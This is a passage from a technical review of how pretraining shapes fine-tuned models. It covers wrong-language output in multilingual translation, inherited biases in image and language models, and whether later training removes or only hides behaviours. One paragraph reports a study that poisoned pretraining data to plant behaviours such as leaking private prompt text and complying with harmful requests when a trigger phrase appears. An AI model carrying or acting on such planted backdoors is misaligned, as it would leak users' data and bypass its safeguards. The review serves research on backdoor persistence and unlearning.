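Another of their datasets is an even harder test because it paired Spanish only with English and French only with German. Each source language always had the same output language, so the tag added 0 bits of information for all four, and a model could have fitted the data perfectly without using it. Standard training still averaged 23.8 BLEU in the four untrained directions that Gu and colleagues report, and decoder pretraining raised the average to 30.9. A model can evidently retain what it learned about the tag in pretraining through a long stage of training that gives it no reason to use the tag.

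*Languages Transferred Within the Encoder* (Qu, Ding and Watanabe, 2024) provides similar evidence from larger models. They fine-tuned mBART50 and M2M, a model pretrained to translate directly between many pairs of languages, on the same English-centred collection of talks in 19 languages. The smaller M2M model has the same number of layers as mBART50, and both models receive the target tag in the decoder.

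| Model | Off-target ratio before fine-tuning | Off-target ratio after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | – | 4.1% |
| mBART50 | 43.6% | 65.3% |
| M2M | 3.7% | 3.3% |

M2M was pretrained to translate each source language into many target languages, so it had to use the target-language tag to determine which language to produce. English-centred fine-tuning then barely changed how often it translated into the wrong language, but made mBART50 do so more often.

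This comparison has two weaknesses. M2M had already trained on the tested directions, so it may have retained its ability to translate between those languages rather than learned to follow the tag in general. The mBART50 in this experiment had also already been trained on translation, so its starting figure of 43.6% reflects more than denoising. The average also hides large differences between directions. Fine-tuning lowered mBART50's French-to-Vietnamese BLEU from 20.6 to 11.8 but raised its French-to-Chinese BLEU from 1.9 to 13.5.

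### Copying without the shortcut, and the shortcut without copying

A model can copy its input and still follow the language tag. Qu and colleagues gave translation models trained from scratch a sentence with a tag for the language it was already in, a combination that never appeared in the training data. A model trained on European Parliament text reproduced German sentences with a BLEU score of 61 and Portuguese ones with a score of 72. It copied because the tag called for output in the same language. Wang and colleagues' pretrained translation model wrote English every time it was given French with a French tag.

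Training that mixes copying with translation can even remove the shortcut. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on German to English and English to French, and it scored 6.0 BLEU on German to French. They then added a denoising task in which the model restored damaged English sentences under an English tag, and the score rose to 31.1. This was nearly as good as translating in two steps through English, which scored 31.7.

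The added task was mostly copying, but it made the tag necessary for English input, since the correct output could now be either English or French. If the three tasks had equal shares of the data, the mutual information between source language and output language would fall from 1 bit to about 0.25. German input was still always paired with English output, so the tag added no information there, and the model must have applied what it learned from English input to German.

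On the United Nations data, the same mixture raised the share of output in the correct language from 57.5% to 95.8%, a slightly larger gain than decoder pretraining had given.

Their results for denoising as a separate first stage are harder to explain with the copying hypothesis. The model learned to restore English text before it saw any translations, so the tag was redundant in pretraining, as it was for mBART50. Average BLEU between French and German still rose from 24.4 to 28.5, about as much as with decoder pretraining (28.3). The gain on the United Nations data was much larger.

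The European Parliament result is weak evidence about the shortcut, because 98.2% of the output was in the correct language even without pretraining, so most of the gain must have come from better translation. The United Nations result is stronger evidence, but it may have depended on pretraining only on English. That model never learned to copy Arabic, Chinese or Russian, so pretraining had not taught it to ignore the tag on those inputs. The placement of its tag may also have helped.

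Tan and Monz found another exception. Their fine-tuned mBART50 scored almost as well in untrained directions as a from-scratch model of the same size, both for languages mBART50 had seen in pretraining and for languages it hadn't. If a habit of copying particular languages caused the harm, the seen languages should have fared worse. But the fine-tuning used so much data that it may have removed the habit for all of them.

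The wrong-language problem can also occur without copying in pretraining. In *Empirical study of pretrained multilingual language models for zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer*, Chirkova, Liang and Nikoulina (2023) fine-tuned mBART and mT5 on English summarisation and question answering, then tested them in other languages. At high learning rates, both models began writing in English. Like mBART, mT5 is given text with parts missing in pretraining, but it writes only the missing parts, so it does not learn to copy the rest, and it uses no language tags.

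Lowering the learning rate almost eliminated the problem. For both models, the best rate for summarisation in languages other than English was a tenth of the best rate for English. The high-rate models had also lost some of their ability to do the task. When Chirkova and colleagues translated the high-rate mT5's summaries into the right language, the translations scored 4.0 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 7.7 for the low-rate model's untranslated output.

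So copying is not necessary for a pretrained model to learn to write English regardless of its input. But this test differs from translation because a summary of a French article should be in French. A model that had kept mBART's tendency to write in the language of its input would therefore appear to be following the instruction, and a low learning rate could help by preserving that tendency. In translation from French to Chinese, the same tendency would produce the wrong language. Chirkova and colleagues also did not train any models from scratch, so their experiments cannot show whether pretraining made the drift worse.

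Denoising pretraining also does not favour shortcuts in general, since BART and mBART mostly chose the intended rule in the grammar experiments. If it does harm in translation, the cause is probably specific to that task, and the redundant tag is the best candidate. Moving the tag does not settle whether it is the cause. The target-tag-only arrangement that Wu and colleagues recommend reduced the odds of wrong-language output by about the same factor in mBART50 as in the from-scratch model. If pretraining had taught the model to ignore the tag specifically in the decoder, we would expect the arrangement to help mBART50 more.

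### The missing experiment

None of these studies pretrained the same model with and without copying and then fine-tuned both on English-centred data. mBART50 and M2M differ in their data as well as objective. Gu and colleagues pretrained only a decoder, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues denoised only English text.

Baziotis, Titov and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining Objectives for Machine Translation*, come closest to the right design. They pretrained models with the same architecture on the same text, and varied only whether they masked words in the input, replaced them with plausible alternatives or shuffled their order. After fine-tuning for English-to-German translation, the three versions scored 33.3, 33.9 and 31.6 BLEU respectively on one test set, compared with 26.2 for a model trained from scratch. The choice of objective made much less difference than pretraining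 itself.

Those scores can't be used to measure any effect on the shortcut, because each model handled only two languages and there were no untrained directions between other languages to test. All three tasks also involved a lot of copying. A model that restores replaced words still copies the other 65%, and one that restores shuffled words copies every word in a different order.

A better experiment would vary copying and the need for the tag separately:

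| | Tag redundant in pretraining | Tag needed in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Model copies most of its input** | mBART's denoising task | Denoising mixed with translation between many language pairs |
| **Model copies little or nothing** | mT5's task, with a tag for the language of the text | Gu and colleagues' decoder pretraining |

All four versions would need the same architecture, languages and amount of training, and the translation pairs used in pretraining could not include the directions in the final test. Each version would then get the same English-centred fine-tuning, repeated over several runs. High off-target ratios across the top row would point to copying as the cause, and high ratios down the left column would point to the redundant tag. If only mBART's task produced high ratios, the harm would depend on combining copying with a redundant tag.

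## Whether biases inherited from pretraining survive corrected fine-tuning data

Experiments on the translation shortcut cannot show what happens to an unwanted association that a model learned only in pretraining, because the fine-tuning data themselves teach that shortcut. mBART's excess copying is inherited from pretraining, and part of it remained after fine-tuning on 4.5 million translations. Most of the direct evidence, though, comes from studies of image classifiers and of social bias in language models.

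Inherited biases often survive fine-tuning on data that leave out the feature the biases depend on. Adding counterexamples works better, especially if fine-tuning can change the whole model, but one bias in face images survived 5,000 counterexamples. Studies disagree partly because researchers call both kinds of data "corrected" or "unbiased".

### Biases planted in image models

Salman and colleagues worked only with images. In their simplest experiment, they added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained a classifier on the altered collection, then fine-tuned it on other datasets that contained no squares. Adding a square to an image the model had previously classified correctly caused an error more often in models pretrained with the squares than in models pretrained on unaltered pictures.

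Cohen-Wang and colleagues' analysis of a linear classifier shows why the bias can survive. If nothing in the fine-tuning images activates the yellow-square feature, that feature's weight keeps its pretrained value, however long fine-tuning lasts. The parts of a deep network are less separate, so fine-tuning may weaken such a bias by accident.

Salman and colleagues also tried more natural biases and several kinds of fine-tuning data:

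| Association in pretraining | Fine-tuning data | Training only the last layer | Training all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares with dogs | No squares | Bias persists | Persists, but more weakly |
| Yellow squares with dogs | Squares spread randomly over all classes | Partly persists | Removed |
| People with dogs, but not with cats | No people | Persists | Persists |
| Men with old faces, women with young ones | Women only, half of them old | Persists | Persists |
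| Men with old faces, women with young ones | Equal numbers of old and young men and women | Persists | Persists |

The last row shows the most troubling result. In pretraining, 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. Half of the 10,000 faces in the balanced fine-tuning set were young men or old women, which contradicted this association. The resulting model was still more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced faces.

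Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found that bias persisted after fine-tuning on unbiased data because they froze most of the model's layers. That explanation fits the results with yellow squares but not those with faces, where the bias persisted even when all the layers could change. One possible reason is that the model had the same task in both stages, so it began fine-tuning with a complete rule for guessing age from gender. Signs of gender may also be harder to separate from signs of age than a yellow square is from a dog.

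### How much corrected data is enough

Wang and Russakovsky trained a classifier to recognise gender in photographs of celebrities and then fine-tuned it to recognise 11 other attributes, using 1,024 images for each. They compared it with three models pretrained on other attributes, such as wearing a hat. The gender-pretrained model was more gender-biased than all three for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for the other seven. It was more likely to inherit the bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, or harder to see than gender.

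More fine-tuning data made the choice of pretrained model matter less. The gender-trained model and its comparison model became equally biased at about 512 fine-tuning images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. These images were not corrected, so the models still learned whatever gender bias the data contained.

To test corrected fine-tuning data, Wang and Russakovsky changed the share of women among the people with bags under their eyes. The next table gives results for MoCo, a pretrained image model. AUC measures how well the classifier separates people with bags under their eyes from people without them (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The gap is how much more often the classifier wrongly found bags under men's eyes than under women's, in percentage points.

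| Share of women | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, existing images reweighted | Gap, existing images reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (original) | 0.88 | 46 | 0.89 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

So a modest correction removed most of the bias and lowered accuracy only slightly. Collecting new images worked better than giving more weight to the existing ones. With only 128 images, the correction had to be stronger. In a similar chair-recognition test with 5,000 images, raising the share of women from 20% to 40% cut the gap from 2.4 points to 0.2 without lowering AUC.

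However, this is weaker evidence about inherited bias than the paper's title suggests. The original fine-tuning data were themselves skewed towards men, and that skew may account for much of the 46-point gap. Wang and Russakovsky also ran the correction on general-purpose pretrained models, not on the gender-trained model whose bias they had traced to pretraining. Their results show that better data can reduce a model's total bias, but not how much of the inherited bias the correction removed.

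### Frozen layers and learning rates

Freezing layers matters, since random yellow squares removed the planted bias only when Salman and colleagues trained the whole network. But freezing may not make correction impossible. Wang and Russakovsky point to earlier work in which retraining only the last layer, on about 130,000 celebrity photographs, helped a model overcome a spurious correlation. The type of network matters too. Most of Salman and colleagues' experiments used ResNet-18, and less of the yellow-square bias survived when they trained all the layers of other networks.

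How the learning rate affects inherited bias is an open question. Wang and Russakovsky tried rates from 0.001 to 0.1, but only to find the most accurate model, and Salman and colleagues did not compare different rates. In Chirkova and colleagues' summarisation experiments, low rates kept more of what mBART and mT5 had learned in pretraining, which suggests that a low rate would also preserve more of an inherited bias.

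### Social bias in language models

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on two tasks: identifying a person's occupation from an online biography, and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The occupation model recognised male surgeons more reliably than female ones, for example, and the toxicity model flagged harmless comments that contained words such as "gay".

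Most of the occupation bias did not come from pretraining. A model trained from scratch had nearly the same pattern of bias across the 28 occupations as the pretrained model (a correlation of 0.93). Reducing the bias in RoBERTa's word representations before fine-tuning also made little difference.

The toxicity bias had a larger inherited part. Steed and colleagues removed comments mentioning any of 50 identity terms from the fine-tuning data and compared the resulting biases with those of the ordinary pretrained model:

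| Comments removed | Correlation, pretrained | Correlation, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.64 |
| Toxic comments mentioning an identity term | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| All comments mentioning an identity term | 0.93 | 0.09 |

Without pretraining, the model could learn the original pattern only from fine-tuning comments that mentioned these groups. The pretrained model kept almost the same pattern without any such comments, presumably because it had already learned how people use these words online. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the from-scratch model reached only 67.4% accuracy even with the full data, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one. Steed and colleagues also didn't try adding counterexamples, in this case harmless comments that mention the groups.

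Steed and colleagues also tested whether pretraining or the fine-tuning data better predicted the final bias. In the occupation task, RoBERTa's bias before fine-tuning explained only about 3% of the variation. Adding the share of women in each occupation's fine-tuning biographies raised this to 50%. In the toxicity task, the figure rose from 7% to 29% when they added the share of mentions of each group that were toxic. But when they balanced the number of men and women in each occupation, the bias hardly changed, so the share of women probably predicts the bias because it correlates with other differences in how the biographies are written, not because it causes the bias itself.

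*From Global to Local* (2025) supports the view that a model's bias after pretraining is a poor predictor of its bias after further training. It compared versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text. The versions had similar accuracy but different levels of social bias. After they were all trained in the same way on further tasks, few of the 28 comparisons between earlier and later biases showed a strong correlation.

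In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They fine-tuned T5-11B and OLMo-7B on their own and each other's instruction data, with three random seeds for each combination. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. These experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and so might overstate the influence of pretraining, but fully fine-tuned versions of two other models showed the same pattern.

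The two results are compatible if the content of the fine-tuning data matters. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled examples of the same task on which they measured bias. General instruction data probably contain little that bears directly on most of the 32 cognitive biases, so pretraining can influence them more.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) is the closest language-model counterpart to the yellow squares. It poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text to instil four unwanted behaviours, then trained the models as chatbots. Three of the behaviours persisted, including one that made the model reveal private text from its prompt. The fourth, complying with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present, did not survive standard safety training. This may be because safety training directly discourages complying with harmful requests, whereas ordinary chatbot training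 contains little that contradicts the other three behaviours.

More recent work has followed biases that arose naturally. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of language models from different points in training. In one model, social stereotypes emerged within the first 7% of pretraining, and later stages changed them little. The paper concludes that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. That goes further than its evidence, because it examined ordinary post-training and did not test data designed to counter the stereotypes.

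### Persistence that the fine-tuning data explain

A shortcut can also persist through fine-tuning because it remains useful on the new data. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), an image model relied on annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. After all its layers were fine-tuned on X-rays, the model still relied on the annotations in 121 of 123 images where it had done so before. But the annotations were useful for the task in that dataset, so the experiment did not test whether the shortcut would survive corrected data.

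The same caution applies to BEE, a method for finding spurious features that Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. BEE uses a pretrained model that can represent both the inputs and written concepts as vectors. It gives each class a vector of weights, which starts as the representation of the class's name, and trains these vectors on labelled examples. It then looks for unrelated concepts that the trained weights have come to resemble. The score of concept c for class k is

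w_k · M(c) − min_j [w_j · M(c)],

where w_k is the trained vector for class k, M(c) is the concept's representation, and the minimum is over all classes j. A high score means that the concept favours one class much more than it favours some other class. Unlike methods that study a model's mistakes, BEE doesn't need counterexamples to reveal the problem.

One of the concepts it found was "firemen", for the class "fire truck". When Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet recognised the bird in all of them. When the pictures also included firemen, it recognised the peafowl in only 5.3% and labelled 93.4% as fire trucks.

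Păduraru and colleagues report that the correlations BEE finds persist under full fine-tuning. They think these correlations come more from the fine-tuning data than from the pretrained model, because ImageNet classifiers trained independently of CLIP also made errors on the same pictures. AlexNet, for example, recognised only 4.6% of the peafowl pictured with firemen. The persistence therefore shows that training more layers on the same biased data does not remove the correlations, but it gives little evidence about whether an inherited bias survives better data.

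BEE can also help when there are no counterexamples to add. Păduraru and colleagues penalised classifiers for associating the concepts BEE had found with one class more than another. They tested this on bird photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, a partial improvement.

### Inherited and amplified shortcuts

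Removing the relevant examples worked for the translation shortcut, which pretraining had amplified, but not for the inherited toxicity bias. Neither dataset included counterexamples. A likely reason is that the last phase of translation training strengthened an alternative rule, following the language tag. Removing comments about a group gave the toxicity model no better way to classify such comments.

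To remove an inherited shortcut, a developer will therefore usually need counterexamples, and must first know which association to counter. The developer may be able to identify it by comparing the model with one trained from scratch or pretrained differently, but not by inspecting the fine-tuning data.

Some biases do not fit neatly into either category. Itzhak and colleagues measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, on a scale from −1 to 1. On one version of the test, instruction training moved T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. Neither model showed much bias before this training, but the study's wider experiment suggests that pretraining largely determined which biases fine-tuning would bring out. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) describes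 a similar case, in which a misleading cue in the prompt made language models abandon correct answers. The rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after the first stage of instruction training, although the pretrained models already contained a weak internal trace of the bias.

Testing only a pretrained model's outputs would have given little warning of either problem. It would also have missed the translation shortcut, which appeared only during fine-tuning.

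## Whether later training removes a behaviour or only hides it

Output tests can also mislead when later training seems to have removed a shortcut behaviour, because a little more training may bring it back.

In several experiments, a model's outputs changed well before the internal features behind them did. But how long those features lasted varied widely, and none of the experiments tracked a shortcut that pretraining had strengthened. So it is still unknown whether generalisation training, which nearly eliminated wrong-language output, removed the translation shortcut or only hid it.

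### How an output can fall silent while the feature remains

A very small change can silence an output. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. Each reconstructed feature has the form

max(0, s + b),

where s is the network's evidence for the feature and b is an adjustable constant called a bias. If b is low enough, the output is zero even when the evidence is strong.

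They then trained the output layer to stop reporting one feature. The network's detection of that feature fell from 0.85 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Restoring a single bias to its old value raised detection to 0.82.

Restoring the bias worked only because the layer that compresses the features had stayed fixed. When that layer could change as fast as the output layer, detection stayed at chance even after the bias was restored. A simple classifier that read the four numbers directly also did little better than chance, although more flexible classifiers still found traces of the feature. So when a feature no longer shows in the output, it may be almost intact or largely decayed.

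An output can also return without the shortcut returning. When Samanta and colleagues tried a different repair, the output grew larger, but mainly for inputs without the feature. The equivalent in translation would be a model that drifts towards English in general, writing it for every input and every tag.

### Forgetting at two speeds

Luo and colleagues measured how long features remain after the behaviour disappears, using an artificial grammar whose rules they knew exactly. The grammar starts each sequence with one root symbol, replaces it with a pair of symbols, replaces each of those with another pair, and continues for four levels, which gives 16 tokens. The main experiment uses 24 symbols, each of which can expand into any of six pairs. These pairs are synonyms because they all stand for the same symbol.

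The researchers pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions for each symbol. The fine-tuning data contained no new rules, and the training objective had no special penalty for using the omitted expansions.

They tracked two main quantities:

- **Generation:** The model writes sequences freely, and the researchers work out which rule produced each part. The measure is the share of expansions that use an omitted rule, which starts at about 50%.
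- **Representation:** The researchers take a sequence that uses only the kept rules and replace one expansion with an omitted synonym. They then compare the model's internal states for the two versions.

The representation measure is

q = (1/d) · E[h(x) · h(x′)],

where x is the original sequence, x′ is the altered one, h is the model's internal state after standardisation, d is the number of components in h, and E is an average over many sequences. If q is close to 1, the model still treats the omitted expansion as another way of writing the same symbol. For comparison, the researchers also substituted a different symbol, which shows how low q would go if the model no longer recognised the synonym.

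During fine-tuning, use of the omitted rules soon fell almost to zero, starting with the lowest level of the grammar. The time this took at level ℓ was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of expansions kept. With k = 3, it took about five times as long at the top level as at the bottom.

The representation measure stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude longer, then began to fall at about the same time at all three levels tested. Until then, the model could still interpret the omitted rules when they appeared earlier in a sequence, and it predicted the next token almost as well as the grammar allows.

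Prompting did not reveal the old behaviour that the model had retained. Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sequence, written partly with omitted rules, and had it write the second half. It almost always continued with the kept rules. An evaluator who tested for the old behaviour this way would probably have concluded that it was gone.

### Why the features last longer

Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by how the weights move. They trained with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each update so that its size is roughly the learning rate η. If the updates to a weight keep pointing the same way, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their direction fluctuates at random, most of the movement cancels out and the weight moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is then:

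- **Consistent updates:** t ≈ D/η
- **Random updates:** t ≈ (D/η)²

Fine-tuning consistently makes the omitted outputs less likely, so the behaviour changes in a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. It doesn't consistently strengthen or weaken the features that recognise the omitted rules. Those features weaken only as random noise in the updates accumulates, which takes a time proportional to 1/η².

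Suppose a behaviour disappears after 1,000 steps and its features decay after 100,000. With a learning rate 10 times lower, the behaviour would take 10 times as long to disappear (10,000 steps), but the features would take 100 times as long to decay (10 million steps). A developer who fine-tunes at a low rate is therefore more likely to stop after the behaviour disappears but before its features decay.

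The measurements fit this account well. Across three learning rates spanning a factor of ten, the generation curves lined up when the researchers rescaled time by η, and the representation curves did so with η². In another test, they changed the training objective so that it stopped lowering the probability of outputs that were already very unlikely. Use of the omitted rules levelled off at a small value, but the features decayed at the same pace as before, so continued suppression was not causing the decay.

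The theory of the fast stage is less complete. A simplified version of the model, which cannot form new features, reproduced the timing only for the lowest-level rules.

Two common adjustments to training changed how long the features lasted. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, while the other adjustment pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values θ₀:

- **Weight decay:** θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ
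- **Pull towards the pretrained weights:** θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

λ sets the strength of each adjustment, which takes effect over about 1/(ηλ) steps. Strong weight decay made the features disappear sooner. The pull delayed their loss, and a strong enough pull prevented it throughout the run. Neither changed how quickly the model stopped using the omitted rules. Developers sometimes use this kind of pull to protect useful abilities during fine-tuning, and it would presumably also protect the features behind an unwanted behaviour.

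### Relearning before and after the features decay

If the features survive, a model should need less training to recover the behaviour than to learn it for the first time. Luo and colleagues tested this by retraining fine-tuned models on the full grammar and counting the steps until omitted rules again made up 45% of expansions.

While the features were intact, the model relearned rules at the upper three levels faster than a randomly initialised model learned them. After the features had decayed, it kept this advantage only for the top-level rules. These results come from a single run.

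However, relearning speed is an imperfect measure of what remains. Relearning slowed as fine-tuning continued, even before the features began to decay, because the model gave the omitted rules lower and lower probability. However early the retraining began, the model also took longer to relearn the lowest-level rules than a new model took to learn them, because learning such easy rules took fewer steps than undoing their suppression. The translation shortcut is also a simple rule, so slow relearning would not prove that training had removed it.

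The researchers found a similar pattern in a small language model with 34 million parameters. They pretrained it on documents that switched at random between English and French from sentence to sentence, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French. To test whether it could still process French, they compared its internal states for normal French sentences and for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two became much more alike only after about 100 steps, which suggests that the internal states were then losing information about what the sentences meant.

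When retrained on both languages, a model that had spent 100 steps on English recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 or more steps on English, relearning French took almost as long as it did for a model that had only ever seen English.

Weight decay is unlikely to explain the loss. Its timescale at the settings used, 1/(ηλ), is about 167,000 steps, which is longer than the whole fine-tuning run, and models trained without weight decay behaved similarly. The pattern also appeared when training kept French and dropped English, and when Turkish replaced French.

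The gap between the two stages was much narrower here than in the artificial grammar. Many fine-tuning runs last longer than 1,000 steps, so the result does not imply that features normally survive fine-tuning. Each version of the fine-tuning was also run only once.

Evidence from larger models is weaker still. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model for writing code, on Python files they had converted to a single style of indentation or a single way of formatting text. The models showed a similar separation between the two stages only "in limited cases".

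### Thin wrappers around old abilities

Hidden abilities sometimes depend on a very small part of a network. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained transformers to count particular letters in a string, mostly "a", and then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

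This shortcut fails on strings where the two counts are unrelated. Models that had rarely counted "b" in pretraining used the shortcut, while those that had counted "b" more often could avoid it, as long as some of the fine-tuning examples broke the pattern.

Jain and colleagues describe the "add one" step as a wrapper around the old counting ability. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the count of "a" was still present inside the network. When they then removed just 5 to 15 neurons, the model regained much of its ability to count "a" and became worse at its new task.

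Retraining gave a less dramatic result. Models that had used the shortcut relearned to count "a" in about 3,000 steps. A comparison model, which had first learned to count "b", needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Models that had counted "b" often in pretraining recovered their ability to count "a" in 100 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers also trained language models on simple children's stories, then tried several methods to stop them from writing plot twists, including filtering twists out of the fine-tuning data. The next table shows how often twists appeared when the researchers retrained the models to write them, at the higher of two learning rates.

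| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists filtered out | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering plus randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never pretrained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The last two rows give the most useful comparison because those models started at the same rate. Of the two, the model that had once learned to write twists recovered faster. Filtering alone never removed the behaviour, so the behaviour's quick return after filtering is weak evidence of hidden abilities. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each figure comes from only 16 stories. If so, differences of 20 or 25 points could partly be due to chance.

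### A forgotten language leaves a faint trace

A behaviour can leave traces even after training has destroyed most of what supported it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then abruptly switched them to another, to imitate children who are adopted abroad and lose their first language.

One set of models learned German for 8,400 updates and then French. To measure how much German remained, the researchers connected each model's encoder, which processes the sound, to its original German decoder, which produces the text. After about 4,000 updates on French, accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%. The decoder scored 25.4% with shuffled input, so by then the encoder was providing almost no useful information.

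Some traces of German survived in the first four of the encoder's 12 layers, which process sounds before the model sorts them into speech units such as vowels and consonants. These traces stopped fading after about 15,000 updates, even though the researchers never lowered the learning rate to protect them.

These traces made relearning slightly faster. The models reached 70% accuracy on German in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had only learned French. Learning any earlier language might have provided some of that advantage, so the researchers also tested models that had learned English before French. The models with early German needed 12.8% fewer steps than those, which means most of the benefit came from German itself. Swapping the earliest layers between models reduced the advantage more than swapping later ones.

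These traces persist, which seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' finding that unused features eventually wear away. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that early layers resist change because later layers depend on them. If some of the sound features that the model learned from German are still needed for French, training will keep correcting random drift in them, but it won't do so for features that no longer serve any purpose.

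By this reasoning, the parts of the translation shortcut should last a long time. After generalisation training, the model still reads English and writes French, so it still needs to represent both languages. Wang and colleagues' scores showed that the treated model can still translate French into English. The important question is whether it still tends to do so when the tag specifies another language.

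### A feature can outlast the shortcut

None of these studies directly tests a shortcut that pretraining has amplified. Luo and colleagues removed outputs that were correct under the original grammar, and Plantinga and colleagues studied the loss of a useful ability. Jain and colleagues included a shortcut, but they revived the underlying counting ability, not the shortcut.

Luo and colleagues' experiment also differed in that its fine-tuning data directly lowered the probability of the omitted outputs, whereas generalisation training weakens the shortcut only indirectly, by training on English input. Applying the two-speed account to translation is therefore an inference.

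Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, offer more direct evidence about a shortcut in a pretrained model. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, using several methods to discourage it from relying on word overlap. One gives each training example a loss of

−(1 − p_b)^γ · log p_m,

where p_m is the probability that BERT gives to the right answer, p_b is the probability given by a deliberately weak model, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The weak model relies heavily on shortcuts, so examples that a shortcut gets right count for less. With γ = 2, for instance, an example that the weak model answers correctly with 90% probability keeps only 1% of its usual weight.

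A simple classifier trained on BERT's internal states measures how easily word overlap can be read from them. The last column shows how much the states help to predict whether the words overlap, and a score of 1 means that they don't help at all. The second column covers only HANS pairs where the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Version of BERT | Accuracy where overlap misleads | How easily overlap can be read |
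|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 1.4 |
| Pretrained only | – | 1.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.9% | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning with the strongest correction | 75.3% | 4.8 |

The corrected model relied on overlap much less, but information about overlap was easier to find inside it. In six of seven cases across the shortcuts and datasets tested, information about a shortcut was easier to find in models that resisted it better. This may be because a model has to detect overlap to identify when it is misleading.

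This result shows that finding the feature is poor evidence that the shortcut survives. For translation, measuring how easily the rule itself returns would be more informative. The result does not show whether a later training stage removes a shortcut, because the correction was in place throughout fine-tuning.

### A relearning test for the translation shortcut

Relearning times need a baseline, but *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a test for factual knowledge that avoids this need. They apply an unlearning method to a set of unrelated facts, retrain the model on some of them and test it on the rest. The retraining facts give no clue to the others, so any recovery must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before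 unlearning.

A shortcut is harder to test this way because it is a general rule. French-to-English examples could teach a model the same rule for Japanese, even if the model had never had the shortcut. The test therefore needs a comparison model that never learned the shortcut. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) similarly compares unlearned models with models trained without the unwanted data. Relearning is not always faster than learning for the first time. In *UNO* (2025), image generators that had unlearned a handwritten digit were slower to learn to produce it than models that had never seen it.

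For translation, the comparison model should be able to translate into the centre language without having learned to do so regardless of the tag. A model trained with two centre languages would suit, since Wang and colleagues found almost no wrong-language output from such models. The full test would use four models:

| | Shortcut formed, then treated | Shortcut never formed |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained** | One centre language | Two centre languages |
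| **From scratch** | One centre language | Two centre languages |

All four would finish with the same phase of generalisation training. Romanian would be a good main centre language, because the treated pretrained and from-scratch models ended with the same off-target ratio. Using it would remove most of the difference in starting points that complicates the English results.

The researchers would then add a small, known number of supporting examples to each training batch, such as French and German sentences with Romanian translations. They would measure how soon the models started writing Romanian when given Japanese sentences with a tag for Chinese. Testing a language missing from the supporting examples would show whether a general rule had returned. They would also record the probability of Romanian at the first word.

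The result for each kind of starting point is the proportion of steps saved:

savings = 1 − N_treated / N_never,

where N_treated is the number of steps for the model that once had the shortcut and N_never is the number for the model that never did. If the two needed 100 and 400 steps, for example, the savings would be 75%. Positive savings would mean that generalisation training had left part of the shortcut in place.

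Wang and colleagues found that a few supporting examples sustained the shortcut, and proposed that pretraining makes it easier to recall. Comparing the savings of the pretrained and from-scratch models would then test this idea. Larger savings in the pretrained model would support it. If the savings were similar but both pretrained models learned the shortcut quickly, the better explanation would be that pretrained models pick up any simple rule from a few examples.

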